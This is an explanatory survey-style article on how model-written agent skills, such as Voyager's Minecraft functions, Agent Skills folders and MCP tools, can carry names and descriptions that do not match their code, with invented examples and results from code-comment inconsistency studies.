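# When the names and descriptions of model-written skills do not match their code

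## How agents store, describe and reuse the programs they write

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, filling in web forms or moving a robot arm. Some agents write short programs to do this, keep the ones that work, and reuse them for similar tasks. To find a stored program later, the agent relies on a function name and a few sentences about what the program does, which a language model often wrote too. This text can be wrong about the code without anyone intending it. A program can pass its test, enter the collection under a false description and stay there, because the agent that picks it and the person who reviews the collection may both read only the description.

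A *skill* is a reusable program, or a package of instructions and code, that an agent stores for later tasks. Its *body* is the code or instructions that carry out the task. Its *name* is the identifier that other code uses to call it. Its *description* is the natural-language text attached to it, either a docstring (a comment at the top of a function that documents it) or a separate summary. The agent collects its skills in a *skill library*. A *composed skill* is one whose code calls other stored skills.

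*SoK*, a survey of research on such skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill as a tuple $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. The applicability condition $C$ takes the agent's observations and goal, and returns 1 if the skill suits the situation and 0 if it does not. The policy $\pi$ picks the next action or calls another skill from the library, which allows skills to be composed. The termination condition $T$ signals when a calling program can resume. $R$ is the callable interface, which consists of the skill's name, parameters and result type. Under this definition, a web search is not a skill because it is a single fixed operation, and a plan usually isn't one because the agent makes it for only one session.

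### Names as interfaces in robot code

A function's name can be useful before anyone writes a description. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the programs that control a robot. A person gives a command, such as to stack the blocks in the empty bowl. The system puts the command into a prompt as a code comment, below a few worked examples, and OpenAI's code-writing model Codex continues the text with Python that the robot runs. For the stacking command, Codex wrote a program that looks up the bowl and the blocks and passes them to `stack_objs_in_order`, a function that did not exist.

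The system is designed to handle this. It parses the generated program, finds calls to undefined functions, and prompts the model again to define each one, giving it the function's name and arguments. For `stack_objs_in_order`, the model returned a short loop that puts each object on top of the one before it. If a new function calls another undefined function, the system repeats the procedure until every called function is defined. The system can keep the new functions for later programs to call, building up a library.

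When the model writes code, then, a function's name is most of its specification. In another example, the model had to compute the area of an object's bounding box using a function named `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`, with no description of what it returned. The model inferred from `xyxy` that the function returned two pairs of corner coordinates, and correctly multiplied width by height. Liang and colleagues advise prompt writers to choose specific names, which gave more consistent code. In one arm controller, the model treated certain parameters as matrices only after their names ended in `_mat`. Models were already good at writing code to fit a name in 2022. On the team's test set of 37 robotics problems, whose function headers had no docstrings or explicit type hints, the strongest Codex model passed 81% when it wrote each solution in one piece and 95% when it could invent helper functions and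 fill them in afterwards.

Those percentages come from unit tests that people wrote, and a robot working in a kitchen has no such tests. Before running a program, the system checks that it contains no import statements, no special variables beginning with a double underscore and no calls to two Python functions that execute arbitrary code. These checks block some dangerous code but don't test whether `stack_objs_in_order` stacks anything in order. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct. When the model later writes a program that calls the function, it has only the function's name to work from, unless its prompt includes the body again.

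The method was still in use in 2025, when *LMPVC and Policy Bank* described a voice-controlled industrial robot. A locally run model replaces Codex and writes the robot's code in the same two passes, first calling undefined functions and then defining them. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits *Code as Policies* with giving clear form to a line of systems in which generated code is the control interface.

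### The Voyager loop

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) added a success test and a written description. Its agent plays Minecraft by writing JavaScript functions and sets its own tasks as it goes, such as mining stone, crafting a shovel or killing a zombie.

A round begins when GPT-4 proposes a task. The system fetches skills that look relevant, and GPT-4 writes a function that attempts the task using those skills and a set of basic commands. The prompt specifies a generic, reusable function whose name lets a reader infer the task. GPT-4 therefore names its own code before anyone knows whether the code works.

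The game then runs the function. GPT-4 receives the error messages and the game's chat log, and can revise the code over at most four rounds before the agent moves on. After each round a second instance of GPT-4, the critic, decides whether the task succeeded. The critic receives the task, some background advice, and the agent's state after the run (its inventory, equipment, position, health, hunger, nearby blocks and the contents of chests). It does not receive the code. Worked examples in its prompt show it that rotten flesh in the inventory means the agent has killed a zombie, and that a full hunger bar means it has eaten. These inferences are sensible but can fail, since the flesh, for example, might be left over from an earlier fight.

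Wang and colleagues avoid some of this test's limits by telling the model that generates tasks not to propose placing or building, because the player's status text does not show where a torch was placed. They also report that the critic rejected some successes, as when it did not accept spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. The critic is still useful, since the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items without it. But it tests an outcome, and many different programs can produce the same outcome.

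A program enters the library and gets a description only after it succeeds. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model than the GPT-4 that wrote the program, writes the description. Its prompt contains the function's code, including any comments GPT-4 left, the name of the main function, and instructions to summarize the function in at most six sentences without mentioning its name or any helper functions. The prompt doesn't include what happened when the code ran. The description is therefore GPT-3.5's interpretation of the code, and the published algorithm has no later step that compares the two.

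The system next uses a model to turn the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It stores the program with this embedding as the search key. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it, and the system combines this with feedback from the game to form a query. The library returns the five skills whose descriptions are closest to the query, and their code goes into GPT-4's prompt. Wang and colleagues tested the search on 309 samples and found the right skill in the top five in 96.5% of them and in first place in 80.2%. These figures measure only how well the search finds a skill, so a false description that resembles the query would do as well as a true one.

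The paper prints some of the finished skills in full, including `craftWoodenPlanks`. This function first checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none. It then uses the result of that first check to choose which kind of plank to craft, without checking the inventory again. An agent that starts without a log would therefore mine one and then try to craft planks of an undefined type. Presumably the agent already had a log in the run that got this skill accepted, so the faulty branch never ran. A summary that followed the code line by line would probably still describe the function as mining a log when there is none and then making planks.

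The other, `catchFiveFishSafely`, is a composed skill because it calls another skill, `craftFishingRod`, to get a fishing rod. It then walks to water and fishes five times, retrying whenever the game cancels a cast. GPT-4 may have used "Safely" to refer to the retries, but this is unclear. The function never checks the agent's health or looks for nearby monsters, though someone who read only the name would probably expect it to.

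Reusing skills improved results, though the samples are small. With the library, one run in three reached diamond tools, the highest level measured; without it, none did. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, an agent that had played no part in writing it. On four new tasks with three attempts each, AutoGPT went from no successes to four. An agent can benefit from skills it did not write, but it starts with no experience of using them that could help it recognize a misleading name.

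### Agent Skills and progressive disclosure

The Minecraft agent used its library in a single game. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced a general format for storing skills, and that December it published the format as an open standard that other companies' agents can use. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that must give a name and a description. The main text follows and usually consists of instructions for the model. The folder can also hold further documents and scripts. The main text and the scripts together make up the body.

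The agent reads skills in stages, a design called *progressive disclosure*. At the start of a session, it loads only the name and description of every installed skill. If the model judges from these that a skill is relevant to the task, it opens the full SKILL.md. If that file points to further documents, the model opens them only when it needs them. In Anthropic's example, a skill for handling PDF files keeps its instructions for filling in forms in a separate file, which the model reads only when there is a form to fill in.

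A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives the length of a skill's name and description as about 50 tokens, a full SKILL.md file as about 500, and reference files as 2,000 or more. For a library of 200 skills, the names and descriptions would take up about 10,000 tokens and the SKILL.md files about 100,000. Loading hundreds of skills in full for every task is therefore impractical, so a short text has to stand in for each one.

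In Jiang and colleagues' tuple, that short text serves as $C$. Neither Voyager nor the Agent Skills format requires a skill to contain a coded test of whether it suits the task. A search model or a language model instead estimates whether the skill fits from its description, and the estimate can be no better than that text. Anthropic tells skill authors to pay special attention to the name and description because the model uses them to decide whether to trigger the skill.

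The two designs differ in whether the model is shown a skill's code after choosing it. Voyager puts the code of the selected skills into the prompt, so GPT-4 can read it before calling it. In the Agent Skills format, the model can run a bundled script without loading the script into its context. In the PDF skill, for example, a ready-made Python program extracts the form fields, and the model needs only the output. This saves tokens and gives repeatable results. It also means that a model can choose a script by its description, run it and use the output without reading the code.

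People wrote many of the early skills in this format. Anthropic also encourages users to have its model Claude record successful approaches as instructions and code within a skill. It hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Anthropic recommends auditing skills from less trusted sources, starting by reading the bundled files. This advice is aimed mainly at malicious skills, but reading the files can also reveal honest mistakes.

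### An invented example: `place_gently`

Suppose that a household robot has written itself a skill for setting things down. The robot and its code are invented, and small enough to take in at a glance:

```python
def place_gently(obj, target):
    """Lowers the object until contact is felt, then releases."""
    if held_object() != obj:
        pick_up(obj)
    x, y, surface = top_of(target)           # in metres
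    move_held_object(x, y, surface + 0.20)
    move_held_object(x, y, surface + 0.02)
    open_gripper()
```

The heights refer to the underside of the object. The robot carries the object to a point 20 cm above the target, lowers it to 2 cm above the surface, and opens the gripper. The object drops the rest of the way and lands at about 0.6 metres per second. The code never reads a force or touch sensor, so no contact is "felt". If the estimate of the surface height is a few centimetres too low, the arm will press the object into the surface, and nothing in the code would stop it.

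The robot's success test checks only whether the object ends up on the target. Suppose the first task is to put a sponge on a shelf. The skill drops the sponge from a height of 2 cm and passes because the sponge stays where it lands. The skill is then stored in the library as `place_gently`, with its docstring as the description. The robot could later use it to put away a wine glass, which the drop might break.

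Code can do what this docstring describes. The pick-and-place command that Liang and colleagues supplied to their tabletop robot lowers the gripper until it detects contact and only then switches the suction off. A `place_gently` built that way would leave a sponge in the same place as the invented one, and the robot's success test would give both the same result.

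## What counts as a mismatch between text and code

The docstring of `place_gently` is false because the code never senses contact. It is harder to tell whether the name is also false, because "gently" doesn't specify a speed. It helps to split the text into separate claims and compare each one with what the code does when it runs.

A claim has a condition and a promise, which programmers call a precondition and a postcondition. Let $s$ be the situation in which an agent calls the skill: the arguments, the state of the computer and, for a robot, the objects around it. Let $f(s)$ be everything that happens when the body runs in that situation, including the value it returns and any files or objects it changes along the way. A claim with condition $P$ and promise $Q$ is true of the code if

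$$\text{for every } s \text{ such that } P(s),\quad Q(s, f(s)).$$

A description's claim is false if the code breaks the promise in even one situation that meets the condition. Most descriptions leave the condition out. For example, "Returns the text of every message in the folder" states no condition, but nobody would take it to cover a disk that fails halfway through. The unstated condition is the range of situations a reader would think normal for that library. Deciding that range takes judgement, so some arguments about whether a description is wrong are about the condition, $P$.

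A skill has a mismatch when a claim in its name or description is false in this sense, or when $f(s)$ includes something that users need to know and no claim covers.

### Over-promise, contradiction and under-promise

In an over-promise, the text contains a claim about a behaviour or safeguard that the code lacks. This invented function overwrites the old report and makes no backup:

```python
def save_report(text, path):
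    """Saves the report and keeps a backup of the old version."""
    path.write_text(text)
```

In a contradiction, text and code both settle the same point and settle it differently. Here the code sorts by time of last modification, smallest value first, so the oldest file comes out on top:

```python
def newest_first(files):
    """Sorts files from newest to oldest."""
    return sorted(files, key=lambda f: f.stat().st_mtime)
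```

In an under-promise, the code does something relevant that the text leaves out. The call to `unlink` below deletes each message once the function has read it:

```python
def read_inbox(folder):
    """Returns the text of every message in the folder."""
    texts = []
    for message in list(folder.glob("*.txt")):
        texts.append(message.read_text())
        message.unlink()
    return texts
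```

All three could pass a quick test. A new report does appear on the disk, a list of one file is in the right order whichever way the function sorts, and the returned messages match the originals.

An over-promise can be hard to distinguish from a contradiction. The docstring of `place_gently` over-promises about sensing contact, but it also contradicts the code about the moment of release, which is at contact in the docstring and 2 cm above the surface in the code. The label matters little, since the text is false either way. The distinction between false text and missing text matters more. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) treats over-promises and contradictions as signs of an error in either the code or the documentation, and under-promises as mere incompleteness.

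A skill's name can also misdescribe its code. *A New Family of Software Anti-patterns*, which introduced the term "linguistic antipattern" for misleading wording in software, covers conflicts between a function's signature, documentation and behaviour. It makes sense to judge the name and description separately, because correcting one does not correct the other. If someone changed the docstring of `place_gently` to "Releases the object 2 cm above the target", the docstring would be true, but the name would still be doubtful.

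### Which omissions matter

Every summary leaves things out, and a description that covered every line would be no quicker to read than the code. If any undescribed behaviour counted as an under-promise, nearly every description would be a mismatch.

One proposal counts an omission as a mismatch when knowing the missing fact would change a caller's decision to use the skill. This gives the right answer for `read_inbox`, because an agent that has to summarize the day's mail would not pick a skill that deletes it. Leaving out whether the function uses one loop or two would not count, because no caller's choice depends on it.

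However, the proposed test needs two changes. First, it should apply to any caller that the library could reasonably serve, because one particular caller, such as an agent that has to empty the inbox, might want the deletion. Second, it should include facts that affect how an agent calls a skill or what it does afterwards, even if they don't change which skill it chooses. For example, if an agent knew that a robot skill leaves the arm stretched out over the table, it would probably still use the skill and then retract the arm. Similarly, knowing that a length parameter is in centimetres affects only how an agent should call the function.

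With those repairs, the test counts too many omissions as mismatches. Almost any function fails on some odd input, and a caller with that input would want to know, but a description of about 50 tokens can't list every such case. Whether an omission is a mismatch must therefore also depend on how likely the situation is and how much damage it does. Even a ten-word description should mention that a function deletes someone's mail, but it can leave out a slight delay. There is no obvious formula for the cases in between.

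What the agent has read by the time it decides also matters. In the Agent Skills format, the description may omit a warning that appears in the full SKILL.md file. This omission can mislead the agent when it selects the skill, but not after it has opened the file.

Omissions do most harm where a reader would assume the opposite. Reading a message doesn't normally delete it, so a description that doesn't mention deletion leaves the reader with a false belief. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts skill inconsistencies into the same three directions but sets under-promises aside as typically benign. It defines an under-promise as an undocumented capability, and an agent that overlooks a capability usually loses only an opportunity. But an undocumented side effect can do much more harm, which is a reason to be careful about treating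 under-promises as benign by default.

### Ordinary bugs, vague names and lies

Code has a bug when it doesn't do what it should, and this can happen without a mismatch. Suppose an agent needs oven temperatures in Celsius but writes a function that converts them to Fahrenheit, with a docstring that accurately describes the conversion. The code is wrong for the task, but it matches its description. A mismatch can also occur without a bug, when correct code has a false description.

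A vague name such as `process_items` makes it harder to find the right skill, but it contains hardly any claim that could be false. Voyager's `catchFiveFishSafely` is less clear, because whether the name is true depends on what "safely" refers to. It is sensible to use the meaning most readers would assume, since the agents and people who use the library can't know what GPT-4 meant. Most would assume it refers to the player's safety, and on that reading the name is an over-promise.

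A false description of code counts as a mismatch whether its author lied or made a mistake, because the definition does not depend on motive. A lie can be harder to catch, though, because someone who wants to deceive can choose wording that will get past a check.

### Bugs or bad comments

When text and code disagree, someone has to decide which to change. Software engineers call this problem code-comment inconsistency. *iComment: Bugs or Bad Comments?* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) calls it a bug when the code breaks a correct comment, and a bad comment when the code is correct but the comment disagrees with it. A bad comment doesn't affect how the program runs, but it can lead the next programmer to write a bug.

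Their tool checks only comments that contain rules, such as "Caller must hold instance lock!" A lock prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The tool splits comments into sentences, tags the parts of speech and looks for a topic word such as "lock" together with words that often accompany it, such as "hold" or "acquire". To measure how closely words $A$ and $B$ go together, it uses

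$$\text{cosine}(A,B) = \frac{P(A,B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}},$$

where $P(A,B)$ is the probability that both occur in the same comment. The researchers labelled 543 comments by hand, which took them a little over two hours, and used these to train a decision tree, a classifier that sorts items by a series of simple questions. The tree assigns each comment to one of 12 templates, such as "lock R must be claimed before entering function F". The tool then fills in the names from the grammar of the sentence and the surrounding code.

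Next it follows the possible paths through the program and counts the places where the code obeys the rule and the places where it breaks it. From these it calculates a support ratio:

$$SP = \frac{\text{supports}}{\text{supports} + \text{violations}}$$

Tan and colleagues suggest treating each violation as a suspected bug when the ratio is above 80%, because the rule is then probably right, and suspecting the comment when the ratio is below 25%. If nine of a function's ten callers take the lock, the tenth looks like a bug, and if only two do, the comment looks out of date. If five do, the tool reports nothing. Tan and colleagues lean towards blaming the comment, reasoning that programmers test code before release but cannot test comments.

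Tan and colleagues ran the tool on the Linux operating system, the Mozilla browser suite, the Apache web server and Wine, which runs Windows programs on Unix. It extracted 1,832 rules and reported 98 inconsistencies. The researchers examined each report by hand and judged 60 of them real:

| Project | Rules | Bugs | Bad comments | False reports | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
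| Linux | 1,209 | 30 | 21 | 32 | 14 |
| Mozilla | 410 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Wine | 149 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Apache | 64 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 mismatches when the paper appeared, 12 as bugs and 7 as bad comments. For the other 41, the division into bugs and bad comments is the researchers' best guess.

The developers decided whether the comment or the code was wrong using knowledge that neither contained. In one Linux driver, a function reset the hardware without taking the lock that the comment required, and the developers fixed the code. In Mozilla, a comment required callers of `ConvertToSID` to hold a lock that the code had just released, and the developer replied that he should have removed the comment. Linux developers identified another comment as a leftover from the original version of the code. Counting how often the code did what a comment required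 would not always have given the same answers. One Linux function goes through a list once, without a lock, beside the comment "surely we need some locking for traversing the list?" No code took a lock to traverse the list, so a count would have suggested that the comment was wrong, but the developers ruled the missing lock a bug and fixed it.

Some comments are true only under a condition they leave out. Tan and colleagues searched Mozilla's bug tracker by hand and found comments on eight networking functions, including `PR_Write`, that described the function as blocking (making the program wait) until the operation finishes. This is true for sockets (network connections) in one mode but not in another. Mozilla developers wrote faulty code because they believed the comments.

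### What changes in code do to comments

Many comments that don't match their code were accurate until the code changed. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) examined the full history of 1,500 Java projects and found that programmers changed a comment along with the code in 13% to 20% of code changes. The rate was 69% when they changed only the variable declarations in a function, but 3% for fixed values such as numbers and strings. In one project, a developer corrected a misspelled setting from `connectionTimeoutMillis` to `connectTimeoutMillis` but left the old spelling in a usage example, so anyone who copied the example would have brought the bug back.

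Wen and colleagues warn that many code changes don't call for a new comment, so the remaining 80% or so is not a rate of mismatch. Because a summary is an abstraction, a good one should stay accurate when the details it omits change. In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier work for counting every code change without a comment change as an inconsistency. They had GPT-3.5 compare the meaning of comment and code instead, and found that inconsistent changes were about 1.5 times as likely as consistent ones to lead to a change that introduced a bug. This is a correlation, and hurried work could produce both the inconsistencies and the bugs.

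Wen and colleagues also read 500 changes whose notes mentioned updated or outdated comments. Of these, 362 did concern comments, and they sorted them into six groups:

- application logic (136), such as a wrong account of a parameter or of the steps of an algorithm
- code design and quality (80), including reminders that outlived the work they called for and old names that survived a renaming
- formatting and readability (63)
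- maintenance (17), mostly rewording to make a comment less likely to go out of date
- copyright and licences (10)
- other changes (56)

In 35 of the application-logic cases, the comment was wrong about the code, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had always been wrong or had become wrong later. In another 25, programmers were updating the comment to match new logic. These counts don't measure how often the comment, rather than the code, is wrong, because the search selected cases where a developer had already decided to change the comment.

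### Skills without an author to ask

The developers who answered Tan and colleagues could remember what the code was for, or look it up. A model-written skill may have nobody who can do that. If someone later asks the model what the code was meant to do, it will produce a new interpretation, which may not match whatever led it to write the code that way. That leaves the task request, the description and the tests as evidence, and these can disagree.

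The request behind `place_gently` was to put a sponge on a shelf. Judged by that request, the code is fine and the docstring is wrong. The code also passes the success test, since the sponge ends up in the right place, but that test doesn't check the docstring. If the docstring is the standard, the code has a bug. A later request to put away a wine glass would be a reason to use the docstring as the standard, but it is poor evidence of what the code was for because it came after the code was written.

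Neither the request, the test nor the description should always take precedence. A request describes only the first use of a skill that the agent stored for many uses, and a test covers only what the tester could observe. How much weight a description deserves depends on where it came from. Tan and colleagues could use comments to find bugs because a comment and its code are partly independent accounts of what a programmer wanted. Voyager's descriptions are much less independent because GPT-3.5 wrote them from little more than the code. If such a description disagrees with the code, the most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 summarized the code poorly. In *Code as Policies*, by contrast, the model invents a function's name first and then writes a body to fit it, so the name is closer to a specification and a disagreement is more likely to indicate a bug.

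Counting callers won't help much either. A new skill has none, and models write the later ones after reading its name or description, so those callers will tend to match the text whether or not it is accurate.

The definition of a mismatch therefore doesn't specify whether the text or the code is at fault. Changing either one can remove the mismatch. Rewriting the skill's name and docstring to match the 2 cm drop makes the library accurate, but the robot still has no way to set down a glass. Changing the code to check a contact sensor gives callers what the old text led them to expect, although a skill that depended on the old timing might stop working.

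### Hard cases

Voyager's `craftWoodenPlanks` presumably worked in the run that got it into the library, but it fails when the player starts without a log. A description of it as mining a log if necessary and then making planks is false, because that description covers starting without a log. The description applies to all the situations in $P$, and the tests sampled only some of them. A narrower description, such as "Makes planks from a log in the inventory", would fit the same code. The fault is also an ordinary bug, since the function's branch for a missing log doesn't work.

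Suppose a robot has a skill called `lift_up_to_5_kg`, and a technician replaces its gripper with one that can hold only 2 kg. The name was accurate but now overstates what the robot can lift, although nobody has edited the name or the code. What the code does depends on the hardware it controls, so whether the name matches the code can change over time. Wen and colleagues found a similar case in ordinary software, where a comment described version 8.5 of the Tomcat web server as unreleased and went out of date on the day of the release. Fan and colleagues put conflicts between a skill and its runtime environment in a separate category. That distinction is useful for repair, but these conflicts mislead an agent that reads the name in the same way as other mismatches.

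A description can also match a function's own lines but be false because of another function it calls. Suppose a composed skill, `set_table`, carries each glass to the table and calls `place_gently`, which drops it. The description "Calls `place_gently` for each glass" would be true, but "Sets each glass down without dropping it" would be false. Since $f(s)$ includes everything that happens during the call, the definition counts a mismatch in `set_table` as well as in `place_gently`. Repairing `place_gently` would remove both.

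Finally, suppose the robot uses `place_gently` only on wooden blocks, which a 2 cm drop doesn't harm. The docstring is still false, because it describes using a sensor to put things down, and the robot doesn't use one for blocks either. If "gently" means without damage, the name is true of blocks, and it would not be a mismatch on a robot that handles nothing else. But a household robot is also expected to handle glasses, and neither the name nor the docstring limits the skill to blocks. On a household robot, the name is therefore an over-promise from the day the robot stores the skill, even if it never picks up a glass.

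## How wrong descriptions arise and how common they are

The name `place_gently` was misleading from the day the robot stored the skill. Other skills enter a library with accurate names and descriptions that become false later, when the code or something it depends on changes. Both kinds of error can happen without much carelessness, as the invented examples below are meant to show.

### Text written from the request

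A model often chooses a function's name and docstring before it has worked out the code. The text then describes what the user asked for. Suppose a user tells an agent to book a meeting if everyone is free:

```python
def book_if_all_free(people, start, end):
    """Books a meeting if everyone invited is free."""
    if my_calendar.is_free(start, end):
        my_calendar.add(start, end, invite=people)
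```

The agent can read only the user's calendar, so the code checks that calendar and invites everyone. If the other invitees happen to be free the first time, the meeting goes ahead and the task counts as a success.

Descriptions can also be wrong for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools to agents. As with skills, the model picks an MCP tool by its name, description and list of inputs, without seeing the code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a trading tool that submits orders to the exchange immediately, although its description says that the user must approve each one first. They suggest that many false descriptions list features that the developer intended but never built. They infer this from the finished tools and did not trace how the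 descriptions were written.

### Text written from a few successful runs

Many systems write skills by summarizing records of what an agent did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes a common first step, in which the system keeps only the runs that were successful, informative or representative. Suppose an agent has processed three invoices from one British supplier and stores this:

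```python
def parse_date(text):
    """Converts a written date to a date object."""
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The docstring covers any written date, but the code handles only one format, which puts the day first. It stops with an error on the American date 12/25/2026, and for 03/04/2026 it returns 3 April instead of 4 March without an error or warning.

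Summarizing many runs can make the text too general in the same way. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies model-written skills using a pipeline in which a model first lists the useful patterns and pitfalls in each run. The model then merges these lists in groups, removing duplicates and generalizing, until one list remains, and turns that list into skills. A condition such as "for British invoices" could drop out at any merge.

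Failed runs can help here, because a failure on an American invoice would show where the skill stops working. Huang and colleagues include failed runs, and *SkillGen*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues, compares them with successful ones. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) instead builds its callable skills from successful runs. Even a system that uses failures can learn only from those that have happened, so it can't learn from a failure on an American invoice if the agent has never seen one.

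### Repairs that leave the text alone

When a stored skill fails, an agent may fix the code and leave the description as it was. This function originally had only the lines that fetch a price:

```python
def current_price(item):
    """Fetches the item's current price from the shop."""
    try:
        cache[item] = shop.fetch_price(item)
    except TimeoutError:      # added after a failed run
        pass
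    return cache[item]
```

The repair stops the function from failing when the shop's website is slow, provided it has fetched the price before. It also means the "current" price may be a week old.

Human programmers also change code without updating its description. In the Java projects that Wen and colleagues studied, comments seldom changed along with the code. Automatic repair could make this omission more frequent because there are more repairs. *SkillX*, for example, revises its skills automatically using feedback from running them. A system like this needs to check the description at every revision, even those that seem too small to matter.

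Voyager avoids part of the problem because GPT-3.5 writes the description after the last repair. But GPT-4 chose the function's name in an earlier round and can keep it when rewriting the code. Comments left over from earlier versions can also mislead GPT-3.5.

### Old names on wider skills

As a library grows, an agent may combine skills that overlap. Here it has merged a function for deleting drafts into one for archiving reports:

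```python
def archive_report(path, remove_drafts=True):
    """Copies a finished report to the archive."""
    shutil.copy(path, ARCHIVE)
    if remove_drafts:         # from clean_up_drafts
        for draft in path.parent.glob("*draft*"):
            draft.unlink()
```

The old name is worth keeping because other skills call it and would break if it changed. But those skills now delete drafts too, and the description a model reads doesn't mention the deletion.

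The extractor in Huang and colleagues' pipeline can create, update and delete skills, and the system validates each one against a schema, which specifies the fields a skill must have. Such a check can reject a skill with no description, but it can't detect that a description is out of date.

Copying can also leave an old description on new code. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that is described as providing local weather forecasts but whose code looks up exchange rates. A developer may have copied a weather tool and changed everything except the description, though the published example doesn't show whether this happened.

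### Changes outside the skill

As with the robot whose gripper was replaced by a weaker one, a description can become false while the skill's own code stays the same:

```python
def share_with_team(file):
    """Shares a file so that only the team can open it."""
    link = drive.create_link(file)
    team_channel.post(link)
```

The docstring is accurate as long as `create_link` makes links that only team members can open. It becomes false if the storage company changes the default so that anyone with the link can open the file. It could also become false if the agent edits another skill in the library. One bad name can also lead to others, as happened in LILO, a system that names the functions in its library.

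### Why the success test misses these errors

Let $s_0$ be the situation in which the agent tried the skill, and let $G$ be the condition that counts as success on that task. The admission test checks whether

$$G(s_0, f(s_0))$$

holds. For a claim in the description to be true, $Q(s, f(s))$ has to hold in every situation $s$ that meets the condition $P$. The description doesn't appear in the test at all. If someone swapped the descriptions of two skills, both skills would still pass. In Voyager the description doesn't even exist yet when the critic approves the program.

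Running the skill more often helps catch some errors. Suppose a claim is false in a share $p$ of normal situations, and the task fails whenever this happens. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 10%, the problem goes unnoticed 90% of the time with one run and 59% of the time with five, and it takes 29 runs to get this below 5%. But an agent's early tasks are usually not a random sample. Running the skill on thirty invoices from the same British supplier would not show whether it handles American dates correctly.

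Repeated test runs won't reveal a wrong description if the success condition doesn't check what the description claims. A test of `book_if_all_free` would probably check only that the meeting is on the calendar, and a test of `archive_report` only that the copy is in the archive. `current_price` returns a plausible number even when the price is out of date. The test of `share_with_team` may have been good when the agent ran it, but the agent won't be prompted to rerun it when a storage company changes its default.

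### How often models misdescribed code in 2024

The most direct measurement of false model-written descriptions comes from comments on ordinary software. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) took 180 public methods (functions that other parts of a program can call) from Java projects in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs. They chose methods with long human-written comments, partly because a detailed original makes it easier to judge a new one. StarCoder, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each wrote a new comment for every method without seeing the original, for a total of 540 comments.

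The first author compared every comment with the human-written one, the method's code and any methods it called. A comment counted as inaccurate if one or more of its statements were false. The second author independently labelled a subset, and the two then agreed on labels through discussion. The first author's labels matched the agreed ones in 87% of the cases they examined.

At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, along with about a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's. Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3's errors into four types:

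- **Wrong intent.** A comment said that a compression setting accepted every method on a list, when the developers supported only some of them. Nothing in the code showed this.
- **Nonexistent references.** A comment referred readers to a method called `addOption`, which the relevant classes did not contain.
- **Missing context.** A comment said that a returned object held start and end positions in the source code. The object's own definition, which the model had not seen, had no such fields.
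- **Misread code.** A comment said that the method raised an error if a parameter was not positive. The code in front of the model returned the special value "not a number" instead.

Missing context and misread code were the more common types of error. Both matter for skill libraries because a model may describe a composed skill without seeing the skills that it calls, and showing the model more code would not prevent misreadings.

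Kang and colleagues tested nine existing tools, including four built to detect inconsistencies between code and comments, on the 141 GPT-3 comments that the researchers could label without doubt. None of the tools gave significantly different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments.

They then tried turning the comments into tests. They gave GPT-3 a comment and the method's signature (its name and inputs) but not its body, so that the tests would follow the comment instead of the code. GPT-3 listed the comment's testable claims in the form "when this condition holds, the method does that". Given some example tests and class details, it then wrote three tests for each claim. They ran these tests against the real code.

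A failed test doesn't prove that a comment is wrong, since the test itself may be bad. The method needs only a weaker assumption, that tests pass more often when the comment is accurate. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate and $p_2$ the chance if it is not. Treating the tests as independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a comment is accurate after $n_p$ passes and $n_f$ failures:

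$$\text{odds after} = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{n_p}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^{n_f} \times \text{odds before}$$

If $p_1$ were 0.8 and $p_2$ were 0.6, each pass would multiply the odds by 1.33 and each failure would halve them. Taking logarithms turns this into a score, $n_p - w\,n_f$, where $w$ is the number of passes needed to cancel one failure (about 2.4 with these invented numbers). In the experiment, the score worked best with $w$ above 10. This fits the labelling, because a comment with nine true statements and one false one produces mostly passing tests but still counts as inaccurate.

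The best result was an ROC-AUC of 0.67. This is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, so guessing would give 0.5. It excludes errors of intent and nonexistent references, which tests can't be expected to catch. With one cut-off, the method discarded 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of all the comments were inaccurate, about 27% of the comments it kept would still be inaccurate.

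Individual tests could be more useful than the overall score. According to one comment, a method returned nothing when it did not recognize a column name. The generated test called the method with an unknown name and got an error instead, which showed a developer which statement was false. Other tests failed for bad reasons. One needed a file that did not exist, and another tested a claim GPT-3 had made up from a note that a method was out of date.

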